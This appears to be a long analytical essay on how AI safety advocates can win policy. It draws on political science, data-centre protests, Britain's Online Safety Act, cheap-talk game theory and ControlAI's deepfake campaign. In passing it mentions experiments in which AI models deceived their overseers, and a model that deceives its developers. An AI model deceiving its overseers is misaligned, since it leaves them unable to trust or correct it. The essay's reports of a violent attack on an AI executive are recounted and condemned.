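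In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether any of this changes the common view that the rich have more say. Enns agreed that influence probably rises a lot near the very top of the income scale, but the data don't reach that far. A family at the 90th percentile could be two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Advocates therefore shouldn't cite Gilens and Page as proof that public pressure is useless. They should still take the other findings seriously, because Enns also finds that interest groups matter, and nobody disputes that large majorities often fail to get policy changed.

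Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist who studied corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Hardly any voters follow takeover law, so legislators lose nothing by deferring to managers, who understand the subject and have the money to lobby on every detail. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. He makes this argument in his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), where he attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and plays down campaign donations.

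Much AI regulation is quiet in this sense. If a legislature raised the threshold for a "frontier" model from 10^25 computing operations to 10^26, the change could free a company from an audit. The company's lawyers would notice, but almost no voters would. A rule on whether chatbots may discuss suicide with children is different, because parents can understand it and remember how their legislators voted.

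Other research mostly supports Culpepper. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) examined 666 votes in the House of Representatives. Members were more likely to vote against their constituents the more money they had received from groups on the other side, and this effect was larger when a natural disaster or similar event had distracted the news media. Lobbyists don't control when such events happen, so this is fairly good evidence that attention itself restrains them. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a very large business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

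But legislators do not always follow public opinion, even on prominent issues. The North American Free Trade Agreement was front-page news in 1993, but *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?* found no sign that members of Congress changed their positions as opinion shifted in their districts. Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld, who wrote the paper, suspect that interest groups mattered more.

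If Culpepper is right, advocates of narrow safety measures end up negotiating where companies are strongest, because they choose technical rules that attract little controversy. They can try to draw public attention to a technical rule, since Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen argue in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* that people create a subject's salience. But even an attentive public rarely reads a bill. Voters may force a legislature to pass an AI safety law and then stop paying attention while lobbyists settle its definitions.

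### Whether legislators follow the public

Legislators have to notice the public's worries before they can act on them. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. In weeks when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical swing, members of Congress tweeted about AI 22% more than usual. When Congress tweeted more, public tweets rose by only about 2%. This suggests that Congress was following the public.

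The public seemed to lead Congress on innovation, where the rise was 20%. The rises for ethics (13%) and competition with other countries (4%) were not statistically significant. Members posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the result doesn't show that Congress ignores the public's moral concerns. Ethics also grew from almost none to about half of members' AI tweets over the three years, apparently for other reasons. The 22% rise amounts to only one or two extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. The data also predate ChatGPT, and the people who tweeted about AI then were hardly typical voters.

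State legislators also seem to follow their constituents' priorities. *Bottom Up?* (Casas et al., 2026) used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to track which subjects state legislators took up, and from whom. The legislators responded consistently to the public in their own states and to members of Congress, and moderately to regional media. They responded most to constituents who support a party and follow state politics closely, according to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary from CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study. A few thousand such constituents may therefore help an AI campaign more than a much larger number of people who are mildly worried.

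Researchers can't randomly assign what the public tweets about, so the public and legislators could each have been responding to the same event, such as a scandal. Phone calls are easier to randomise. In 2011, Bergan (2015) and a colleague worked with a coalition supporting a Michigan bill against bullying in schools. A consulting firm rang constituents of randomly chosen legislators, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to ask for a yes vote to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

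Raising the target from 22 calls to 65 made no detectable difference, perhaps because state legislators rarely hear from anyone about most bills. Calls also worked about as well in safe districts as in competitive ones. This fits Matsusaka's doubts, because legislators who feared for their seats should have responded more where those seats were at risk. In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, summarised in *Writing Your Representatives*, an average of three messages raised support by 20 points. Bergan expects smaller effects on famous and polarised issues, because bullying was an obscure issue on which the parties had not taken sides.

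Lobbyists have had less success in experiments. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four trials with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect on legislators' public positions. Three of the trials were weak tests because they relied on emails and asked only for a supportive tweet. In the fourth, a disabled veteran well known in the building met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators in person, and they were no more likely to co-sponsor the bills he explained. When a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information, support rose by about four points. The briefings in Zelizer's earlier experiment, which won co-sponsors for veterans' bills, may therefore have worked because they came from inside the legislature.

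Camp and colleagues also report an experiment by Alan Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff did not make legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. An AI group with a few good lobbyists and no members might do well to spend some of its budget on finding five worried constituents in each district to call their legislators.

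### What data-centre protests have won

Americans who oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, have organised faster than any group concerned with AI safety. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later (Fortune, 2026). Between January and March 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). That equalled the number of projects for all of 2025 (The Next Web, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, 2026), although the 2025 projects were worth more, at $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter*, 2026).

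| Period | Opposition groups | Value blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| First report, covering two years | 142 in 24 states | $64 billion |
| 2025 | 396 at the end of the year | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 833 in 49 states | About $130 billion |

The $130 billion of projects that headlines often say protesters "blocked" includes delayed projects. The tracker's first summary, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, reported $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the rest. Some of the growth in the number of groups may come from the tracker finding groups that already existed.

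Protesters have changed decisions. In one Pennsylvania town, opponents of a proposed data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. Local councils are an unusually good target because they can refuse permission for a building, and a few hundred angry residents may be enough to unseat a councillor. But councils have no authority to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

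Local opposition to data centres may not make AI safer. Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space. A developer can meet many of these complaints by paying for its own power station and building further from houses, and the finished data centre will still be used to train the same models. Companies can also move. If residents block ten projects and eight move to other counties within a year, the industry loses two projects and some time. That delay could still help advocates who want safety research to catch up, but only if somebody uses the time to do the research.

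The protests may help more by making politicians take on the AI industry for the first time. Senator Sanders called for a national pause on new data centres before he proposed his ban on superintelligence, the order that advocates of a broad movement would hope for. But he had met Soares and Yudkowsky in Berkeley in February 2026, so he may have got the idea for the ban from them rather than from the protests. One case is also weak evidence. Better evidence would be local groups asking for safety tests as well as lower bills, or council members who fought a data centre going on to sponsor AI laws in state legislatures.

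### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act is a better example of a near harm leading to a broad law. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and other sites. In January 2019 her father, Ian, told the BBC that he believed Instagram had helped kill her. Within weeks Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. In April the government published plans to give online platforms a legal duty of care towards their users, with a regulator to enforce it.

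As people learned more, the argument shifted from horrible posts, which a platform could delete, to the recommendation systems that had kept sending such posts to a depressed child and the companies that had designed those systems. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Parliament passed the bill in September 2023, and it became law the next month. The act covers many kinds of illegal content, pornography, fraudulent advertising and search engines, and Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

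The government had already promised to legislate before Molly's father gave his interview, although campaigners sometimes say that her death produced the law. Consultation on internet safety began a month before she died, and ministers promised legislation eight months before the interview. Academics had already worked out the idea of a duty of care. The Russell family's campaign mattered because it helped keep the bill going under four prime ministers, any of whom could have dropped it.

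Advocates should check the dates in stories that credit public pressure with changing policy. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits activists angry about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams with forcing San Francisco to ban police use of facial recognition. But the city passed its ban in May 2019, and police did not arrest Williams until January 2020.

Britain's Online Safety Act was contentious from the start. Ministers dropped rules on material that was legal but harmful to adults after critics called them a threat to free speech. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than scan encrypted messages, and the government promised not to use its power to require scanning until the technology existed. When websites began checking users' ages in July 2025, many people dodged the checks with VPNs, which hide a user's location. More than half a million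 people signed a petition for repeal. The charity that runs Wikipedia took the government to court, and the political party Reform UK called the act censorship.

The UK government refused to repeal the Online Safety Act and has kept adding to it. After the Grok scandal in early 2026, ministers set out to bring more AI chatbots under the act and proposed requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint. Child safety has enough cross-party support that politicians have found it easier to repair an unpopular law than to abandon it.

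Britain designed these rules for social media and had a regulator in place when chatbots arrived, which is a fair argument for starting with near harms. But the act has expanded only to cover more kinds of harm to users. It regulates services that people use, and the danger that worries Soares could arise inside a company before it releases anything. Ofcom cannot stop a developer from training a model, and a campaign about children's safety gives Parliament no particular reason to grant Ofcom that power.

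### How public pressure goes wrong

People roused to act may demand a remedy for a different problem from the one the advocate fears. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, makes this objection in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He argues that popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints may stop raising the risk of extinction altogether. He also thinks AI safety advocates could squander their reputation for expertise.

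Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever is organised will shape the result. Some advocates would divide the work, with the public pressing Congress to act and experts writing the law. This could work, but companies could get the experts' clauses removed without upsetting many voters, because the public never asked for them. Advocates can test a bill by asking which parts would still matter if no child used the product. A ban on companion chatbots for minors, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed, would do little about a model that deceives its developers, while a requirement for independent testing before release might do a lot.

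Pressure can also fail when an issue becomes partisan. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida high school in 2018, students organised some of the largest marches in years. A large majority of Americans wanted background checks on all gun sales. But the parties were too divided to act. Congress passed no major gun law until 2022, and that law did not require background checks on all sales.

AI has not divided the parties in this way so far. Data-centre opponents are active in nearly every state, both Republican and Democratic, and the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws. But action on climate change also had prominent Republican supporters before the party turned against the 2009 bill. Advocates can recruit speakers from both parties and let each side use its own arguments, though they can't control what a president says about them.

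Companies can respond to public pressure with campaign money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Culpepper's argument that money buys less once voters care about an issue may be too hopeful, because a committee can spend conspicuously without drawing voters' attention to the issue. In 2024, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. The advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency, so voters heard nothing about it to object to, but other politicians could see what had happened.

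Advocates can let voters know who paid for such advertisements, and they can raise money themselves. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes the industry's committees. Advocates who accept that help will be allied with an AI company that has its own views on what the law should say.

The worst outcome is violence. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses in his bag. He had written online about extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages over about two years in the public chat group of PauseAI, which condemned the attack and all violence. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house,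 but they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

*The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that political organising makes such attacks less likely because it gives angry people something useful to do. Its main evidence is that decades of alarm about the climate have not led to many attacks on oil executives. This evidence is reasonable but limited, because climate campaigners rarely say that a handful of named people may kill everyone within a few years. The accused man had also already joined the chat of an organised, peaceful group, and that did not stop whatever he did next. However, many people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody, and people with no evident interest in extinction cheered the attack online because they dislike billionaires. Near-harm messages that name a villain can attract violent people too.

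Advocates can at least be strict about their own language. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

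## What happens when each audience can hear the other's message

John Sherman's podcast remarks reached people he had not been addressing. Few advocates have said anything so lurid, but an official's staff can still read a campaign's website before a meeting, and a journalist can ask the official afterwards what the advocate said. If an advocate tells officials that AI is a manageable problem and tells the public that it could kill them, each audience will probably hear the other version.

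McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, imagines a political candidate who promises higher pensions at a home for the elderly, then praises smaller government and lower taxes in a national television interview. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, but a resident who watches the interview may still learn something about his real plans from the difference between them.

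The candidate's promises are cheap talk, which in game theory means statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that nobody can verify. Listeners can sometimes believe cheap talk, but only if they can see that the speaker has no reason to lie. Adding another listener can give the speaker a reason to lie or remove one.

### How one public statement can be more credible

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) uses a model to show when two audiences can believe the same speaker. The speaker knows a fact that the audiences don't. Each audience chooses between two actions and wants its choice to fit the fact. The speaker cares about both choices and may want one of them not to fit.

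Suppose an advocate knows whether a risk from AI is severe or moderate. If it is severe, she gains v1 when officials believe the truth rather than a lie. If it is moderate, the corresponding gain is v2. For the public, these gains are w1 and w2. A negative value means she would do better if that audience believed the lie.

| Gain from honesty | Risk is severe | Risk is moderate |
|---|---|---|
| With officials | v1 = −1 | v2 = 3 |
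| With the public | w1 = 3 | w2 = −1 |
| With both at once | 2 | 2 |

This advocate wants officials to think the risk is moderate, whether or not it is. She may fear that officials who understood how powerful AI could become would rush to build it first. She wants the public to think the risk is severe, because alarm brings in members and donations.

Officials who understand the advocate's position ignore what she tells them in private, because she would call the risk moderate in either case. The public also ignores what she tells it in private, because she would always tell the public that the risk is severe. An audience can believe her in private only if both of her gains with that audience are zero or more.

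Now suppose she has to make one statement that both audiences hear. If the risk is severe and she calls it moderate, she gains 1 with officials but loses 3 with the public. If the risk is moderate and she calls it severe, she gains 1 with the public but loses 3 with officials. She does better by telling the truth in both cases, so both audiences can believe her. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It requires v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 to each be zero or more.

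If the advocate were more tempted to mislead officials, with v1 at −5, she would lose 5 with officials by being honest about a severe risk and gain only 3 with the public. She would then call a severe risk moderate even in public, and neither audience could learn anything from her.

Adding a second audience can also make an honest advocate dishonest. Suppose an advocate has no reason to mislead officials (v1 and v2 are both 2), but her group would lose most of its donations if the public learned that a risk was only moderate (w1 is 1 and w2 is −4). Officials can believe her in a private meeting. In public, honesty about a moderate risk would gain her 2 with officials but lose her 4 with the public, so she would call every risk severe. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it to talks between heads of state, who might only posture if they had to negotiate in public.

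The model has five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Sums | Who can believe her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Both audiences, in private or in public |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 4, 2 | Officials in private, both audiences in public |
| Mutual discipline | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 2, 2 | Both audiences, but only in public |
| Subversion | 2, 2 | 1, −4 | 3, −2 | Officials, but only in private |
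| No communication | −5, 3 | 3, −1 | −2, 2 | Nobody |

An advocate who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together, because if lying to either one brings no gain, lying to both brings no gain in total.

### Why an advocate might still avoid speaking in public

Even when both audiences would believe a public statement, the advocate may not want to make one. Suppose officials already act as if the risk is moderate, and the public already acts as if it is severe. With the mutual-discipline numbers, she gets 2 from an honest public statement. If she says nothing useful, she gets 3 whatever the truth is, because one audience happens to be right, which is worth 3 to her, and the other stays wrong, which adds nothing. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a speaker to refuse to speak in public while perhaps making meaningless statements in private. An official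 has some reason to be suspicious of an advocate who will discuss a risk privately but refuses to discuss it publicly.

Mutual discipline also requires the advocate to have opposite temptations with the two audiences. Many sceptics think AI campaigners want everybody to be alarmed. If they are right, v2 and w2 are both negative, so their sum is too, and speaking in public does nothing for the campaigners' credibility. In testimony on openparliament.ca, an expert witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people had pushed a story that talk of extinction was a corporate publicity stunt. The witness called the story demonstrably false because concern about extinction is decades older than the companies. But listeners who believe the story will discount the warning wherever they hear it.

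Companies have a motive to encourage this kind of suspicion. Chiroleu-Assouline analyses a model in which a firm creates doubt by suggesting that a campaign group may be an extremist group whose lobbying nobody should believe.

In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) let the risk take any value from 0 to 1. Their speaker wants each audience's response to match the risk, but an audience may prefer to do more or less. Suppose officials always want to do 0.5 less than the advocate would like, and the public 0.5 more. If she spoke to each privately, she would overstate the risk to officials and understate it to the public, so neither audience could believe her. If both audiences hear the same message, the two biases average to zero, and she can tell them the exact truth.

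If officials agreed with the advocate and only the public wanted to do half a point more, the average bias would be a quarter of a point. In the paper's example, that is enough to make her public statements uninformative, though officials would have believed her in private. Public statements work best when the audiences disagree sharply with each other but their biases are moderate on average.

Goltsman and Pavlov also show that a speaker can often convey more by making a public statement and then adding private details for each audience. An advocate could publish her overall view of AI risk, discuss the wording of a bill with officials, and tell parents what the bill would mean for their children. Her public statement limits how much her private messages can differ from it.

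### Reputation, evidence and leaks

Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which gives real advocates a reason to be honest in private. Suppose an advocate would gain 1 today by lying to officials, but has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 10 in future meetings. Her expected loss is 2, which is more than the gain, so she tells the truth. By this reasoning, a group that plans to brief the same parliament for ten years is more credible than one that will close after the next vote.

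The possibility of a leak can have a similar effect. Suppose the advocate in the mutual-discipline example meets with officials, and the public hears only what leaks from the meeting. If the risk is severe, honesty leaves her worse off by 1 with officials but better off by 3 with the public if there is a leak, so she does better overall by being honest when the chance of a leak is more than one in three. If the risk is moderate, she tells the truth however likely a leak is. Officials can therefore trust her more if they know that someone in the room talks to journalists.

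Checkable evidence changes the results more. Frechette (2017) describes an experiment with an urn that holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver wins $2 for correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red. If the sender can say anything, he will always say red, and the receiver should ignore him. If he must either tell the truth or say nothing, he will announce every red ball, so the receiver can work out that silence means blue.

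Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, found that mutual discipline disappears when the speaker can prove what she says, because her evidence makes her credible in private without a public statement. An advocate who wanted officials to think a risk was moderate would prove that it was whenever she could, so officials would take a lack of proof as a sign that the risk was severe.

Koessler also found that when the advocate can prove her claims, both audiences might learn the truth in private but not in public. Suppose she loses 3 if officials learn that a risk is severe (v1 = −3) and gains 1 if they learn that it is moderate (v2 = 1), while the reverse holds for the public (w1 = 1, w2 = −3). Suppose also that each audience acts on whichever state it thinks more likely. In private, she would prove a moderate risk to officials and a severe risk to the public, so officials would take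 her silence to mean that the risk was severe, and the public would take it to mean that the risk was moderate. In public, proving either one would gain her 1 with one audience but lose her 3 with the other. She would therefore hide a severe risk if both audiences took silence to mean that the risk was moderate, and hide a moderate risk if they took it to mean that the risk was severe.

Officials can check some of the evidence offered by advocates who warn about extinction, such as the list of people who signed the 2023 statement and the experiments in which AI models deceived their overseers. But the probability of extinction itself is unverifiable, so much of the advocates' message is still cheap talk.

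What an advocate leaves out can also count against her. Gregor explains that in the standard theory, officials read a lobby's silence as a sign that it has no good evidence, though in Gregor's own model a lobby may keep quiet because it already likes existing policy. An official who meets a well-known AI safety group and hears nothing about extinction could reasonably conclude that the group no longer takes the risk very seriously.

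### Honesty in the laboratory

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students who played for money. One student saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "heads" or "tails" to one or two others, who then each chose an action.

With payoffs that should produce mutual discipline, senders told the truth 43% of the time to one receiver alone and 63% to the other alone, but 94% of the time when they had to send both the same message. Subversion also appeared, though more weakly than the theory predicts. Senders told the truth to a receiver who shared their interests 97% of the time in private, but 80% when a receiver with opposed interests got the same message.

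The receivers were worse at judging whom to believe. In the subversion game, receivers who shared the sender's interests acted on the message only 22% of the time, although it was usually true. In the game with one-sided discipline, senders told the truth 92% of the time because a friendly receiver was listening. The other receivers, whose interests conflicted with the sender's, believed the message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the friendly receiver, who was keeping the sender honest. Receivers made fewer mistakes with practice.

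Other experiments give less encouraging results. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) found that speaking publicly made people more honest, but much less than theory predicts. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016), a company with a reason to understate demand advised two possible competitors about the size of a market. The advice was more truthful than theory predicts, but the competitors made no better decisions than they would have without it.

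Students exchanging one-word messages with strangers are in a very different situation from a minister meeting a lobbyist. But if receivers overlook another audience even when it is shown on their screen, a busy official will probably overlook it too. An advocate who says the same thing to everyone should therefore tell the official so in the meeting, perhaps by handing over the article she published that week.

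### Emphasis, omission and false impressions

The advocate in the model lies about how bad one risk is. AI advocates mostly disagree about which risks to mention, and someone who talks to officials about extinction and to voters about jobs may be sincere with both. The model applies to her only if listeners take the risk she raises as a sign of what worries her most.

An advocate whose greatest fear is human extinction from AI might meet with an official about a bill on AI fraud. She could start with fraud and bring up extinction ten minutes later. The official would leave knowing about both risks, so the order is just a matter of good teaching.

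The advocate could also spend the whole meeting on fraud and never mention extinction. The official might then understand the bill but misunderstand why she came. How much this matters depends on what he already knows. If her group's website has "extinction" at the top, he probably won't be misled for long.

An advocate could also falsely tell an official that fraud is the AI risk that worries her most. She could mislead him without saying anything false, too. If he asked why she works on AI and she answered with a true story about a swindled pensioner, he would wrongly conclude that fraud is her main worry, and she would know it.

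Leahy and Alfour (2023) argue in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads other people to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends. They were writing about people who want AI progress to stop but argue only for what seems feasible, because they fear that voicing a more extreme view would lose them influence.

Some readers answered that a lie of omission is not a lie. One pointed out that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, so the two must be different. Alfour's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, treats this as the worst reply of its kind. The oath does distinguish omissions from false statements, but it forbids both, so it does little to excuse someone who leaves things out. A better defence is that witnesses have a special duty to tell everything relevant. Nobody expects a lobbyist to list all her beliefs,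 though people do expect her not to mislead them.

Leahy and Alfour may also have been wrong about what the quieter people believed. A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* reported often saying publicly that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the danger. The commenter adds that this seems costly and politically difficult, and expects it to require clearer evidence of risk. Someone with these views can ask for safety tests rather than a halt without hiding what they believe.

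In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had moved to Washington thought that "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, but agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. If nine out of ten groups never mention extinction to officials, the tenth sounds like a crank, even if all ten are equally worried. The cautious groups get a better hearing partly by making the candid one less credible.

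### The case against hiding extinction

Soares argues against hiding concerns about extinction behind talk of job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use. He says that doing so is dishonest and people notice, that it is probably unnecessary, that remedies for other problems won't stop superintelligence, and that time may be short.

The charge of dishonesty is fair if an advocate gives a false impression of her main concern, but not if she merely starts with another subject. The claim that people notice such dishonesty is weaker. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined more than 200 studies in 2006 and found that people could tell lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Battaglini and Makarov's mutual-discipline games, receivers believed more than 80% of private messages, although only about half were true.

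Soares has a more convincing argument, which doesn't depend on reading faces. He says that arguments about an issue the speaker considers secondary tend not to make sense. For example, an advocate might oppose a data centre because of its water use when her main concern is something else. If the company offers to recycle the water and she still objects, the official will wonder what she really wants, and he can find out from her website.

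ControlAI's briefings suggest that advocates often don't need to hide their concern about extinction from legislators. Soares also prints an endorsement by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but still thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. Evidently, an official doesn't have to accept the whole warning to be willing to discuss the remedy. With the public, advocates may still do better to raise near-term harms, because extinction did poorly in the message tests.

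The point about remedies has more evidence, since Britain's Online Safety Act never applied to the training of AI models. Soares says that friends and acquaintances in policy spent years raising the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism and, as far as he can tell, got nothing that would prevent superintelligence. But like incident reporting, a law requiring AI models to be tested for dangerous biological capabilities could give the government experienced staff who might later test for loss of control.

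His argument about time matters most if superintelligence is neither very close nor very far away. Suppose, for illustration, that a candid campaign would take three years to win a strong law and a campaign that began with near harms would take six. The candid campaign has the advantage only if superintelligence arrives between three and six years from now. Both laws would come too late if it arrived sooner and in time if it arrived later. An advocate who thinks the candid campaign would never win its law should choose the slower one. Soares wrote in 2025 that the heads of AI companies expected AI to surpass human researchers within one to four years, so the dangerous period could plausibly fall in that three-to-six-year window.

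Soares says that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in effective politics. His argument about remedies and time concerns what would prevent the disaster, a question he has studied for years, so it deserves more weight than his predictions of how audiences will react.

### The dispute over ControlAI's deepfakes campaign

ControlAI campaigned for a ban on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024, before it warned Parliament about extinction. The campaign is a hard case because deepfakes did real harm, the group had a larger worry, and its proposed remedy would have addressed both.

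*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) sets out ControlAI's proposal to make creating or spreading deepfakes a crime. The proposal would also make AI developers liable if they failed to take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes, with similar liability for companies that offer models or rent out computing power. Those companies would have to monitor their users and cut off malicious ones, much as banks check their customers for money laundering.

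ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that the group won public support from 64 British legislators and led a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*, the coalition included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights groups.

Two years later, a critic replying to Alfour's essay about ControlAI called the campaign misleading. The critic said it had greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, using cherry-picked statistics and relying on atmosphere instead of argument. The critic also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down. In the critic's view, if AI posed no risk of extinction, heavily regulating it because of deepfakes would obviously not be worthwhile.

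Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said that deepfakes make fraud and identity theft much easier, that most people find fake pornography of real people abhorrent, and that the fakes would inevitably become common once anyone could make them. The public page was short because it was a campaign page, and the report contained the full arguments. He also asked the critic how important ControlAI had made deepfakes seem, and which words had given that impression.

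The critic has a point about the statistics. Miotti and Wasil say deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023, but a rise from 10 cases to 310 would also be 3,000%. The figure comes from Onfido, which sells identity checks. ControlAI also said on its campaign page that no laws effectively limited creating and circulating deepfakes. Yet the report describes a British law against sharing intimate deepfakes, and the ControlAI statement that legislators endorsed says existing law slows such sharing.

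The evidence of bad faith is much weaker. People can fear extinction and also be appalled by fake pornography. A Future of Life Institute announcement quotes an actor and victim of deepfakes who supported the campaign and wanted AI companies held liable. She needed no hidden motive to want that, and ControlAI's staff may have agreed with her. But Alfour has also said that ControlAI ran short campaigns at first to get its funding started, so it may have had reasons besides sincere concern for campaigning on deepfakes.

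Whether ControlAI was sincere is a separate question from what it left out. The report's executive summary discusses threats to personal liberty and global security but doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. The introduction gives a hint of a wider aim, since it favours regulating AI as a technology rather than only its uses. Anyone who looked further would have found that ControlAI had just campaigned on the European Union's AI law.

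The omission hardly matters for the proposal to punish people who make deepfakes, since a legislator can judge that without knowing what else worries the group. It matters more for the duties on companies that rent out computing power, because some legislators would want to know the group's other concerns before deciding. One might think it excessive to monitor cloud customers because of fake images, but reasonable if it also helped governments keep track of dangerous AI. Another might support monitoring to fight pornography but object to building a system for controlling AI research.

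Alfour had helped publish the strict definition of lying only weeks before the campaign began. By that definition, the campaign was dishonest if it predictably led supporters to think that deepfakes were ControlAI's chief concern, and nobody seems to have asked supporters whether they thought so. ControlAI could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence to the report saying that its authors also feared extinction. If that sentence would have driven away some of the 64 legislators, that is a good reason to include it, because they would have considered it relevant.

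The campaign did little to show that near-term harms lead to broad controls. America's Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Britain passed a law against creating such deepfakes the same year. Neither law imposed the kind of duties ControlAI had proposed for AI developers and computing companies.

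ControlAI's earlier campaign to ban deepfakes may also have helped it by giving it contacts in Parliament. Sixty-four legislators had publicly backed that campaign, so the claim that the group's extinction briefings started without contacts there is hard to take literally. At least one of those supporters, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, heard both messages and was not put off, and he opened the January 2026 debate in the House of Lords. But he had worried about advanced AI since long before ControlAI existed, so he was unlikely to feel tricked when the group brought it up.

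## Dividing the messages among organisations

ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes and then against extinction, so critics could ask which danger it was really worried about. Dividing the messages among separate organisations might avoid that problem. One group could warn everyone about extinction, another could negotiate testing rules with officials, and a third could organise parents, with each saying only what it believed. No advocate would have to choose between messages, but each would still be affected by what the others said.

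### The radical flank effect

Suppose a senator hears one group ask for a permanent ban on superintelligence, then hears another ask for yearly audits. The audits may sound modest by comparison, or the senator may lump both groups together as alarmists and stop listening.

Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect. Haines, who coined the term after studying the American civil rights movement, defines it in *Radical Flank Effects* as the benefit or harm that radical groups' actions do to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. As radical Black organisations grew in the 1960s, white donors gave more money to moderate ones such as the NAACP. Cause and effect are hard to separate in this kind of history, because a group may turn to radical tactics when it sees a moderate rival getting all the attention.

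*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect in two online experiments, one on animal rights (1,116 people) and one on climate change (1,656 people). Participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group's radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and its radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

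Participants then rated their support for the moderate climate group out of 100:

| First group's demand | First group is peaceful | First group damages property and throws stones |
|---|---|---|
| Phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all fossil fuel use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

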